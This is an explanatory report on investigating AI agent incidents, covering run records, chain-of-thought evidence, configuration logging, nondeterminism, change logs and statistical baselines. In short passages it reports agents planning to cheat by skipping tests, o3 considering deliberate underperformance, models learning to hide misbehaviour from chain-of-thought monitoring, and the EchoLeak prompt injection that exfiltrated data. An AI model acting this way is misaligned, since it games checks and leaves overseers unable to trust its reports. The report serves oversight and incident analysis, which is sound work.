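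The record should include the final message as the user saw it and the reason the run ended. An agent may stop because it has finished, run out of time, reached a token limit or refused to continue. Wynne and Ududec (2025) note in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that UK AISI increasingly supplements its pass rates with transcript analysis. According to Kirgis and colleagues, UK AISI researchers found that they had underestimated models' abilities in a cybersecurity test because some runs ended in refusals, which counted as failures.

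A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the run failed or showed unexpected behaviour. The record should also contain what the grader saw, the rubric (the written rules it applied) and its verdict, because the mistake may be in the grading. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one benchmark, and overly strict limits on numerical answers that led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5 on another. In a customer's run there may be no grader until a monitoring program or an employee flags the run, and the record should then include that decision.

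### Times and identifiers

Every event needs a timestamp, preferably for both its start and its end. Without timestamps, an investigator can't tell whether the agent deleted a folder before or after it read a suspicious file, or whether two calls overlapped.

At a minimum, each run, session and tool call should have an identifier, so that investigators can connect events that different systems record separately. When an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's separate transcript should include the identifier of the run that started it. Otherwise an investigator may find that a sub-agent was told to "remove everything not needed for the build" and have no way to learn where that instruction came from.

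Where possible, the scaffold should also send its identifiers to outside systems. If it sends the tool call's identifier to the storage provider, both sides can find the same deletion in their logs. Otherwise, they have to match entries by time and folder name, which may be unreliable when many agents work at once. Recording the AI provider's identifier for each response is just as useful. According to Ezell and colleagues, users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation identifier, which the company uses to find its own logs.

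### Matching information to causes

Ezell and colleagues' method sorts causes into three groups that cover different parts of the system, so it helps investigators decide which of these records to check for a suspected cause.

System factors stay the same between uses. The main ones are the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to the situation: how the user defined the task, which tools were available and what information the agent found. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent performed the task, and the term doesn't imply that a model thinks as a human does.

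Any of the four kinds of cognitive error could explain the deleted folder. In an observation error, the agent overlooks an instruction to leave other folders alone. In an understanding error, it treats the backup as clutter. In a decision-making error, it identifies the folder as a backup in its reasoning but prioritises freeing up space. In an action execution error, it plans to delete one folder but puts another folder's path in the call.

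The table gives most of their matches between information and causes, with similar items grouped together.

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Content from outside sources | No | Yes | No |
| Logs of scaffold components | Yes | No | No |
| Chain of thought | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model's responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
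| Times, identifiers and other log metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | No | No |
| System configuration; access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information about tools | No | Yes | No |

Ezell and colleagues value information about configuration and access mainly for reconstructing an incident. Nobody can establish that an agent misunderstood a request without reading the request, yet their table marks the user's prompt "No" for identifying cognitive errors. The "No" entries therefore need some caution, and the table works better as a guide to where to look first than as a reason to leave a field out.

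The framework also covers some of the eight explanations better than others. Changed weights and changed prompts are system factors, while malicious text, ambiguous requests and faulty tools are contextual factors. Serving faults don't fit any of the four main system factors, although Ezell and colleagues say their list is incomplete. A rare sampling outcome also has no obvious place in the framework, because every component may have worked as designed.

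The analysis of EchoLeak shows what investigators can and can't learn without the run record. From public information, they could establish that Copilot's scaffold had failed to catch the malicious email and to stop confidential data from leaving. But the scaffold's design isn't public, so they couldn't work out why. They knew that the attacker's text had arrived by email, but not what kinds of email would trigger the same failure. They also couldn't tell whether the model had recognised the hidden commands.

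To settle these questions, they wanted the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the chain of thought, and documentation of the defences before and after Microsoft's fix. Without that documentation, outsiders could not check whether the fix was adequate. A filter that blocks one email's wording might leave the same weakness open to the next attacker.

### The chain of thought as evidence

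Two agents can delete the same backup folder with the same call for different reasons. In its chain of thought, one may mention a comment in a project file, while the other may describe the folder as leftover build output. The chain of thought would show investigators what to check next more directly than anything else in the transcript.

The chain of thought can also reveal plans that the outcome doesn't show. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI that an agent's chain of thought during an evaluation contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests that its code had to pass. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities, then gave an honest answer. A record of only the final answer would not distinguish this run from one in which the idea never came up.

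Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's chain of thought is not always faithful to what determined its answer. Training can make this worse. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, the model could learn to hide the signs and continue to misbehave. Investigators therefore need to know whether the developer used such penalties in training, because if it did, a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence that none occurred. These findings come from older models, and there is no good reason to expect the same rate of unfaithful reasoning in every new one.

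Investigators should therefore treat the chain of thought as a source of hypotheses. If it mentions the comment in the project file, they can test the comment's effect with replays. They should run the same test even if the comment isn't mentioned, because it may have affected the model without appearing in its reasoning.

Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning. The deployer should then store the summary and label it as one, so that nobody mistakes it for the full text. It should also keep the provider's response identifier, the number of reasoning tokens if the provider reports it, and any encrypted copy of the reasoning that comes with the response. The deployer can't read the encrypted copy, but the provider may be able to. A summary can omit an important sentence, so the lack of any mention of a suspicious file is even weaker evidence in a summary than in the full chain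 of thought.

The deployer can still record everything else: the full prompt it sent, the files, the tool calls and the results. These are enough for the replays, which don't require reading the model's reasoning.

### Two existing formats

OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how software records its operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what each span should contain when the software uses a generative model. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's identifier, name and version, and an identifier for the conversation.

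By default, the April 2026 version of the conventions leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs, because they are often large and may contain sensitive information. Developers have to opt in to record the system prompt, the messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Sample code from Greptime (2026), a database vendor, includes a reminder that prompt capture must be explicitly turned on. Only the type of operation and the provider are always mandatory. Under certain conditions, the conventions also require or recommend other fields, including the model's name, sampling settings, token counts, errors and the tool's name.

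Suppose the customer's coding agent used these defaults. The developer might learn that the agent called a certain model six times and a tool named "delete_folder" twice, and that neither tool call produced an error. The developer could not learn which folders the agent deleted, what the customer had asked for, or what the agent had read. If the agent had deleted the folders with a general command-line tool instead, the record wouldn't show that a deletion took place.

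Opting in solves most of this but leaves some gaps. Software that follows the conventions may let users filter or shorten messages. For documents an agent retrieves from a search system, the conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score, so the text of a malicious document could be missing from that entry. The fields listed for model calls and tool calls also include none dedicated to a filter's decision or a user's approval.

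For production systems with sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. This is probably the best option for incident records, because engineers can monitor the system without reading customers' messages, and investigators can still retrieve them. But the conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not published an official release there by 21 August.

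Inspect records runs in detail because its users run tests and want to study the results. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the events that its logs can contain. A model event includes the messages, the available tools, the settings, the output and any retries. It also shows whether Inspect took the output from a cache, in which case the model produced nothing new at that step. A tool event includes the arguments, the result, any error, and how many bytes Inspect removed if it shortened the result. Other events cover approvals, scores and changes of state, and each span of events can include the identifier of its parent span.

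Inspect's defaults also leave out some detail. It stores raw requests to the model's provider and the raw responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. A fault that alters the hundredth request might therefore not appear in the raw data unless the tester had switched on full logging. Sandbox events keep only 100 lines of each input or output. If a malicious comment is on line 240 of a file, an investigator would have to find it in the tool's result or the next prompt instead.

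Inspect's larger limitation is that it records evaluations, while most incidents happen in products. A developer could still log the same events in a product.

### A transcript of the deleted backup folder

The table shows what a full record of the invented incident might look like. The agent in this version has three tools, which list files, read files and delete folders. Every entry also includes the identifiers of the run and the customer's session.

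| Time (UTC) | Event | Recorded content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07.113 | First prompt sent to the model | Full system prompt; definitions of the three tools; the customer's request: "Delete the build/tmp folder. Leave everything else as it is." |
| 14:02:09.480 | Model output | Call c1: list the files in the project |
| 14:02:09.602 | Result of c1 | build, backup, src, notes.txt |
| 14:02:11.950 | Model output | Call c2: read notes.txt |
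| 14:02:12.031 | Result of c2 | Full text of the file: two lines about release dates |
| 14:02:15.207 | Model output | Chain of thought: "The backup folder holds old builds, so it is temporary too." Call c3: delete build/tmp. Call c4: delete backup |
| 14:02:15.211 | Scaffold's permission check | c3 and c4 allowed; the rule permits any deletion inside the project |
| 14:02:15.377 | Storage system's own log | c4: folder "backup" deleted, 412 files |
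| 14:02:15.390 | Results of c3 and c4 | Both successful |
| 14:02:17.844 | Final output | "I removed the temporary files and the backup folder." Reason for ending: finished |
| 09:30:00.000, next day | Grader's verdict | Input: all the entries above. Rubric: did the agent delete anything outside the request? Verdict: yes |

The storage system's log shows the deletion, so the customer's report is accurate. The model's tool call specified "backup" and the tool deleted that folder, which rules out a faulty tool. The request was explicit, so ambiguity isn't a good explanation either.

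Malicious text is also very unlikely to be the cause. The only outside content that reached the model was a list of file names and two lines about release dates, and neither contained instructions. If notes.txt had contained an instruction for automated tools to delete old backups, malicious text would have been the leading explanation based on the transcript, but investigators would still have needed replays to confirm that it affected the model's behaviour.

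The developer can check for a changed prompt by comparing the recorded system prompt with the one used before the problem began. Even if the two are identical, the model's provider may have changed text that it adds on its servers, so the developer may have to ask the provider.

In its chain of thought, the model treats the backup as temporary, which suggests an understanding error. But the chain of thought doesn't show why the model made this error on this occasion. Changed weights, a serving fault or a rare sampling outcome could each have produced an identical transcript, so recording more of the conversation wouldn't help distinguish them.

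## Which settings and surroundings must be recorded with it?

The developer needs configuration metadata to tell whether changed weights, a serving fault or a rare sampling outcome led to the deleted backup folder. This metadata covers the model snapshot, prompts, sampling settings, scaffold, tools and safeguards in force during the run. The developer also needs to know about the agent's surroundings, such as which files it could reach and what else was changing them.

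One wrong setting can make a capable model score close to zero. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the same model 1,319 maths problems several times and changed only the maximum length of its answers. The model got 0.08% of them right with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The 8-token limit cut off every answer before the model could finish, so anyone who knew only the model's name and score would have badly underestimated it.

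### What to record about the configuration

The table lists the main settings and a mistake that investigators could make without each one.

| Setting | What to record | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Identifier of the exact weights, as well as the product name | Testing newer weights and concluding that the problem never existed |
| System prompt | Version number or hash, linked to the full text | Blaming the model for an instruction that somebody added |
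| Sampling settings | Temperature, cut-offs, seed, token limit, reasoning setting | Mistaking an answer that ran out of tokens for a lack of ability |
| Scaffold | Commit (the identifier of one exact version of the code) | Blaming the author of the prompt for text that the code inserted |
| Tools | Versions, the descriptions given to the model, permissions | Asking why the agent deleted a folder but never why it could |
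| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and approval steps were on, with their versions and thresholds | Concluding that a filter failed when it was off |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions that the product could add to the prompt | Failing to see why the same request works for another customer |
| Feature flags | The value of every switch that turns a feature on for some users only | Testing a product that the customer never had |
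| Routing and hardware | Server, cloud platform, type of chip, build of the serving software | Putting a fault on a few servers down to chance |

A product name is a weak way to identify a model. Providers often offer an undated alias that points to whichever snapshot is current, and they can redirect or remove it. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, recommend logging the model name returned with every response, because the name in the request stays the same when the alias is redirected. The identifier should also specify any compression of the weights. Providers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that this can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning.

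The record should contain the sampling settings that actually applied. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a provider's documentation contradicted what its service did. In one, the output exceeded a supposedly fixed token limit 39-fold. Another provider rejected a temperature of zero. A deployer that logs only the settings it requested could therefore record values that the service did not use.

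Token limits need particular care with models that reason before they answer. When Verma turned on reasoning and set a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all of them and accuracy was 8.4%. Similarly, an agent could look careless because it ran out of tokens while checking a folder's contents.

Tool permissions often explain why a small error did so much damage. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and changed the system until the machine became unusable. In the PocketOS case, a transcript might have shown the agent using an access token without showing that the token gave access to the whole account. The tool's description also belongs in the record because an attacker can hide instructions there, as Ezell and colleagues point out.

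Memory and feature flags are easy to miss because they can differ between two customers using the same version of a product. Suppose an earlier session had saved the note "this customer likes old builds removed". The note would appear in the full prompt, but the developer would also need the earlier session's identifier to find out where the note came from.

### Why identical requests can produce different outputs

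Recording the seed and setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same output. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. A seed is the starting number for the random number generator, so reusing it repeats the same sequence of draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the randomness in sampling, and that the probabilities themselves can differ slightly each time.

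The reason is that computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

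A language model adds up very long lists of numbers for every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why the order of these additions changes. A server groups requests from different users into batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each core of the chip can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum between several cores and then combine their partial totals, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

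The lab argues that the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish, a common explanation for varying outputs, does not affect the routines models normally use to generate text. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce the same outputs, but a user can't control what other people send to the server.

Most of these differences are too small to change the output. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates everything afterwards from different text.

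The lab asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

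An agent's model might assign nearly equal probabilities to listing a folder's contents and deleting it. A different result on a rerun therefore doesn't prove that anyone changed the configuration.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips also affect responses, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the rest of the chain of thought. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) removed the effect of other users by sending one request at a time, and found that outputs could still change if the server reused stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same opening. The provider should therefore record whether a request used this cache.

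The serving software, which runs the model, also matters, but researchers often don't report it. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 papers that used locally run language models. Among papers that released no code, only about 36% named the serving software. Pape and colleagues also ran one model on five serving programs, and its accuracy on maths problems varied by 16.6 percentage points. The success rate of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points on identical weights. Some of this variation came from default settings that a user could correct, rather than from rounding.

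To measure how much commercial services vary, Zhu and Zhang sent a model 100 requests to rank ten candidates and repeated them the next day. The ranking changed for 22 requests, although all the metadata the provider returned was the same on both days. In a later test of 1,000 calls, rankings agreed 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days, so waiting a day made almost no difference. Their task probably exaggerates the problem, because many of the candidates were nearly tied and a single swap counted as a disagreement. The top-ranked candidate was the same about 95% of the time.

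Some providers return a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the server's configuration. Zhu and Zhang found that two of the four providers they tested left it empty. OpenAI's took 19 different values in one day's tests, and responses with matching fingerprints agreed no more often than others. DeepSeek's stayed constant, but its rankings agreed only 87.9% of the time. The fingerprint is easy to save, and a change in it may be a useful clue, but a match doesn't show that the conditions were identical.

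Providers could use batch-invariant kernels for everything, but these are slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to handle 1,000 requests normally and 42 seconds with its best deterministic version. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output slowed the whole batch of 11 and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reported throughput losses of up to 74% and proposes a scheduling method that reduces them, so the slowdown may shrink.

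Batch-invariant kernels may not be enough either. Zhu and Zhang used them to run an open model on their own server, and its rankings differed in 1.28% of comparisons when the server was quiet and in 10.75% when eight other streams of requests were running. This conflicts with the lab's perfect result, but Zhu and Zhang tested only one model on one setup, and their record omits the graphics driver version.

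A sensible goal for most developers is to record enough to recreate the conditions closely and replay the run many times. A deployer that uses someone else's model has less to record. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) suggests saving the provider's version string and the date of the call, but notes that these identify a service, not a particular set of weights.

### Three faults at once

The faults that lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 show how hard this kind of problem can be to trace, even for the company that runs the servers. Anthropic serves them on three kinds of chip, through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. It attributed the decline entirely to three infrastructure bugs.

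| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Generally worse answers |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug | From 25 or 26 August; reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Most likely token sometimes missing |

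The wrong servers were configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. The routing fault was rare until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it much more common. It peaked at 16% of requests on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This share is higher than the share of requests because each person sends many messages.

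The fault's frequency also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service but affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. If a customer got bad answers on Google's platform, the cause was almost certainly something else, but investigators could know this only if the report named the platform.

The second fault came from a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up generation sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. This could put Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence, which few other problems do, so it was the easiest of the faults to recognise.

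The history of the compiler bug began in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

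This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. Anthropic later switched to an exact method.

Users had begun to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The symptoms differed between platforms and some users saw no problem, so the reports contradicted each other. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change because the change seemed ordinary.

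Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't see many of the failures they needed to reproduce.

Configuration metadata could ease this conflict, because the server type, chip and software build reveal almost nothing about a conversation. Engineers could sort complaints by these fields without reading any messages. The postmortem does not specify how much of this metadata Anthropic already had, so it is hard to judge how many days this sorting would have saved. Sorting would have helped less with the compiler bug unless the metadata also included the batch size.

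Anthropic said it would run its quality evaluations continuously on live systems and build better tools for investigating users' feedback. It also kept a public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), in which an entry from 18:30 UTC on 12 September adds Opus 3 to the affected models. A company that used Opus 3 could compare the dates in the log with those of its own unexplained failures.

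### What a dated prompt history could settle about Grok

Changes to a system prompt are much easier to trace if somebody keeps each version and its dates. Grok's replies in May 2025 about an alleged white genocide in South Africa are an example. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one such reply, to a question about a baseball player's salary. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the behaviour on 14 May.

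Grok told some users that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt is weak evidence. The behaviour stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of the replies, which made it harder for outsiders to investigate. xAI then announced that an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying the change had circumvented its code review. xAI restored the previous version of the prompt.

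The instruction's timing and subject both match the behaviour, so it is a better explanation than new weights or malicious text in users' posts. Anyone with both versions of the prompt could confirm this by asking Grok about baseball salaries under each. At the time, outsiders had to rely on xAI's word. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, which keeps a dated history of every edit. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also promised extra checks on prompt changes and a 24-hour monitoring team.

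But a prompt history can't explain changes made outside the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer called Elon Musk and Donald Trump major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected further training or adjustments to the output probabilities. Evidence that the prompt was unchanged is useful because investigators then know to look at the weights and the serving software.

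A published prompt history can also be incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was not in the prompts xAI had published. xAI updated its public collection by hand, and he suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

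The July incident also shows why the scaffold's version should be recorded. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that, according to xAI, an update to other code reactivated a set of old instructions for 16 hours. Someone who checked only the latest edits to the main prompt could have missed them. The scaffold's commit would have identified the update, and the full text sent to the model would have included the instructions.

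### Change logs and hashes

A change log is a dated list of everything a developer changes in a system. Each entry should give the exact time, the versions before and after, the share of users or servers that received the change, and the time of any reversal. The share matters because developers often release a change gradually, so two customers may have different versions on the same day. Times should be in UTC. xAI gave the time of its May prompt change as "PST", but California was on daylight time, so the stated time could be off by an hour.

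The log must also include changes that seem too routine to mention, as Anthropic's change of 29 August shows. When statistical tests detect that a hosted model's behaviour has changed, investigators can use the log to find what to reverse.

Developers who don't want to publish their prompts, filters or weights can identify them with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different code, and the file can't feasibly be worked out from the code. If a developer puts the hash of its system prompt in an incident report and later shows the prompt to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the hash to check that the text is the same.

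A version number is easier to read than a hash, but it works only if somebody remembers to change it, so the best record contains both. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, combined the model, prompt template, sampling settings, batch size, seed and software versions into one hash, and its software refused to resume an interrupted job unless the hash still matched. A combined hash detects any change to these items, but incident investigators also need a separate hash for each item to tell which one changed.

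In the invented case, the developer might compare the run that deleted the backup with an ordinary run from the week before.

| Field | Ordinary run | Run that deleted the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (start of hash) | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| System prompt (start of hash) | 2be0 | 2be0 |
| Scaffold commit | a81f | a81f |
| Temperature and seed | 1.0; none | 1.0; none |
| Confirmation before deletion | Off | Off |
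| Serving software | Build 118 | Build 121 |

If the hash was computed from the weights the server loaded, changed weights are not a plausible explanation. The only difference is the serving software, so the remaining explanations are a serving fault or a rare sampling outcome. The developer can replay the run on both builds and compare how often the agent deletes the folder.

A hash can't help an investigator find a cause if nobody kept the original. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that by default stores only hashes of its prompts and responses, to protect private data. The hashes can later prove what somebody sent, but an investigator couldn't find a malicious comment in them. Hashes are enough for the developer's own prompts and weights, since it can keep the originals safely elsewhere, but they can't replace a web page that the agent read once and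 nobody saved.

An outsider could identify a very short text by hashing likely guesses until one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, keeping the string secret, and storing it with the original.

A hash in a log also doesn't prove that the server used the file. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes running models on hardware that can confirm what software it is running, with separate hashes for the weights, sampling settings, filters and serving code. This would be valuable if outsiders didn't trust the developer, but it requires much more than an ordinary log, and a developer looking for its own bug can start with the log.

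### The agent's surroundings

Two runs with the same configuration can still turn out differently if the agent's surroundings differ. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a short description of the setting. The agents attempted cybersecurity challenges inside a Linux container, an isolated environment where they could run commands and Python code. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, with no limit on time or number of actions.

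The record should include which network addresses the agent could reach and which connections the system blocked. A coding agent that can't download a library it needs might remove the parts of the program that depend on it. An engineer who repeats the task with a working connection may never see this happen.

The state of the files before and after the run is just as important. A list of file names and hashes from each point takes up little space and would reveal any other changes the customer hadn't noticed. To rerun the task, though, the developer needs a full copy of the project from before the run, including the backup folder the agent deleted. Similarly, someone investigating a wrong refund needs the customer's bookings and balance from before the agent changed them.

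Other agents can change the same files. One agent might move old builds into the backup folder while another is clearing old builds away, and each transcript could look sensible on its own. The record should therefore list every agent, person and automated job that could write to the project during the run.

The record should also state whether the run was a test or live use, and what the agent could have inferred about this. Dubois and colleagues told their agents they were solving cybersecurity tasks but didn't explicitly say it was an evaluation. They also cite AgentHarm, an earlier evaluation whose error messages displayed the full path to its files, including a folder called "benchmark". The path revealed the test setting to the model, and researchers discovered the leak only later. A model may behave differently after such a clue, so its behaviour in the test might not show what it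 would do for a customer. The record should also state whether the tools were real or simulated, since an agent in a test may still hold a working password for a live system.

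## How can anyone tell that the behaviour was unusual?

The developer compared the run that deleted the backup with an ordinary one and found that the two used different builds of the serving software. But the developer still doesn't know whether deleting a backup is unusual for this agent. The agent may have done it in one of every few thousand sessions since its launch, and this customer may be the first to complain. If so, the new build is probably not the cause, and going back to the old one wouldn't stop the deletions.

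### The parts of a baseline

A baseline is how often, and in what form, a behaviour occurs under stated normal conditions. It needs five parts:

- a behaviour, defined closely enough that two people would count the same events ("deletes a backup folder the user did not ask it to delete" works, "acts carelessly" doesn't)
- a population of runs, such as all sessions by paying customers
- a period
- a detection method, such as customer complaints or a search of the storage logs
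- a denominator, the number of runs in which the behaviour could have occurred and someone would have noticed it

The denominator is the easiest part to get wrong. It should include only sessions in which the agent could have done what is being counted. Suppose the agent deleted four backups in 100,000 sessions, but in 60,000 of those sessions it could only read files or the project had no backup folder. The rate is then 4 in 40,000, or 1 in 10,000. Dividing by all 100,000 sessions would make the problem look 2.5 times rarer than it is.

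Developers can often build a baseline from records they already keep for other reasons, such as usage counts and storage logs. The panel on anomalous phenomena similarly suggested that NASA use a network of 160 weather radars to separate interesting objects from clutter.

Whether behaviour is unusual also depends on what it is compared with. Comparing the same product over time is usually the most helpful for finding a cause, because investigators can match the date of a change in behaviour with the developer's change log. They can also compare models on the same task. If every model deletes the folder, the cause is more likely to be the request or the tools than one model's weights. Comparing settings, such as tests and live use, or two cloud platforms, can point to a cause in the agent's surroundings.

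The last comparison is with people. A company deciding whether to use the agent may want to know how often its own engineers delete backups by mistake. The comparison is much less useful for an investigation, because an agent that deletes fewer backups than people do can still have recently developed a fault.

### Six deletions after an update

Suppose the developer searches its records and finds 4 deleted backups in 40,000 sessions before an update and 6 in 15,000 sessions afterwards. The rate has risen fourfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,500. But with only ten deletions in total, the increase could be due to chance.

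A simple way to check is the conditional binomial test. It takes the total of ten deletions as given and asks how they would be split if the update had made no difference. The period after the update contains 15,000 of the 55,000 sessions, or 3/11, so each deletion would have a 3/11 chance of falling in it. On average, 2.7 of the ten would. The chance of six or more is

P(X ≥ 6) = the sum, for k from 6 to 10, of C(10, k) × (3/11)^k × (8/11)^(10−k) ≈ 0.03

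So if the update had no effect, the developer would see a split at least this lopsided about 3% of the time. This is a one-sided test, because it counts only increases. If the developer would have been just as interested in a decrease, the developer should roughly double the figure to 6%.

The result is fragile. If one of the six later deletions was reported by mistake, the figure rises to about 0.07. The test also treats the deletions as independent, which they aren't if a single customer ran the same faulty script three times. A developer that tracks 30 behaviours could also see about one result this extreme after every update even if nothing had changed. The evidence is too weak to blame the update, but it easily justifies replaying the run on both versions, which can give a confidence interval for each version's rate.

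### The same figures without any change in the agent

Even a very small p-value would only show that chance is an unlikely explanation. The rate might appear to rise because the developer changed how it detects deletions. Suppose that before the update it relied on complaints, and only a quarter of the affected customers complained. The four known deletions would then represent about 16, or 1 in 2,500 sessions. If the update also introduced a monitor that catches every deletion, the six found afterwards would give the same rate, with no change in the agent's behaviour.

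The mix of users can have the same effect. Suppose the agent deletes backups only when a user asks it to tidy up a project, and the update came with an advertisement for this use.

| Type of session | Sessions before | Deletions before | Sessions after | Deletions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying up | 4,000 | 4 | 6,000 | 6 |
| Everything else | 36,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Total | 40,000 | 4 | 15,000 | 6 |

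The rate in tidying sessions is 1 in 1,000 in both periods. The overall rate rose because these sessions went from 10% of the total to 40%. More customers are losing backups, so the developer still has a problem to solve. Requiring confirmation before each deletion would make tidying safer, but reverting the update would not.

To rule out these explanations, the developer can run the new monitor over stored transcripts from before the update and compare sessions of the same type. The developer can't do either if it kept only the totals. The monitor will also make some errors, which the developer has to measure separately.

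Totals can hide a real fault as well. Suppose 1% of ordinary requests lead to a complaint, but 10% of those sent to a badly configured server do. If 0.8% of requests go to that server, as in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, the overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.07%. Nobody would notice this in the total, but anyone who counted complaints by server would see a tenfold difference.

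### What to do without a denominator

Customers, journalists and people who maintain incident databases usually have only reports, so they can't calculate how often a behaviour occurs. Drug safety analysts have the same problem and often use the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a given reaction with the share for all other drugs. For AI, the ratio can compare one software version with all others.

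| | Reports of deleted folders | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other versions | c = 10 | d = 490 | 500 |

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = (12 ÷ 200) ÷ (10 ÷ 500) = 3

Deleted folders account for 6% of the reports about the new version and 2% of the other reports. This is a good reason to look into the new version, but it doesn't mean that the new version is three times as likely to delete a folder.

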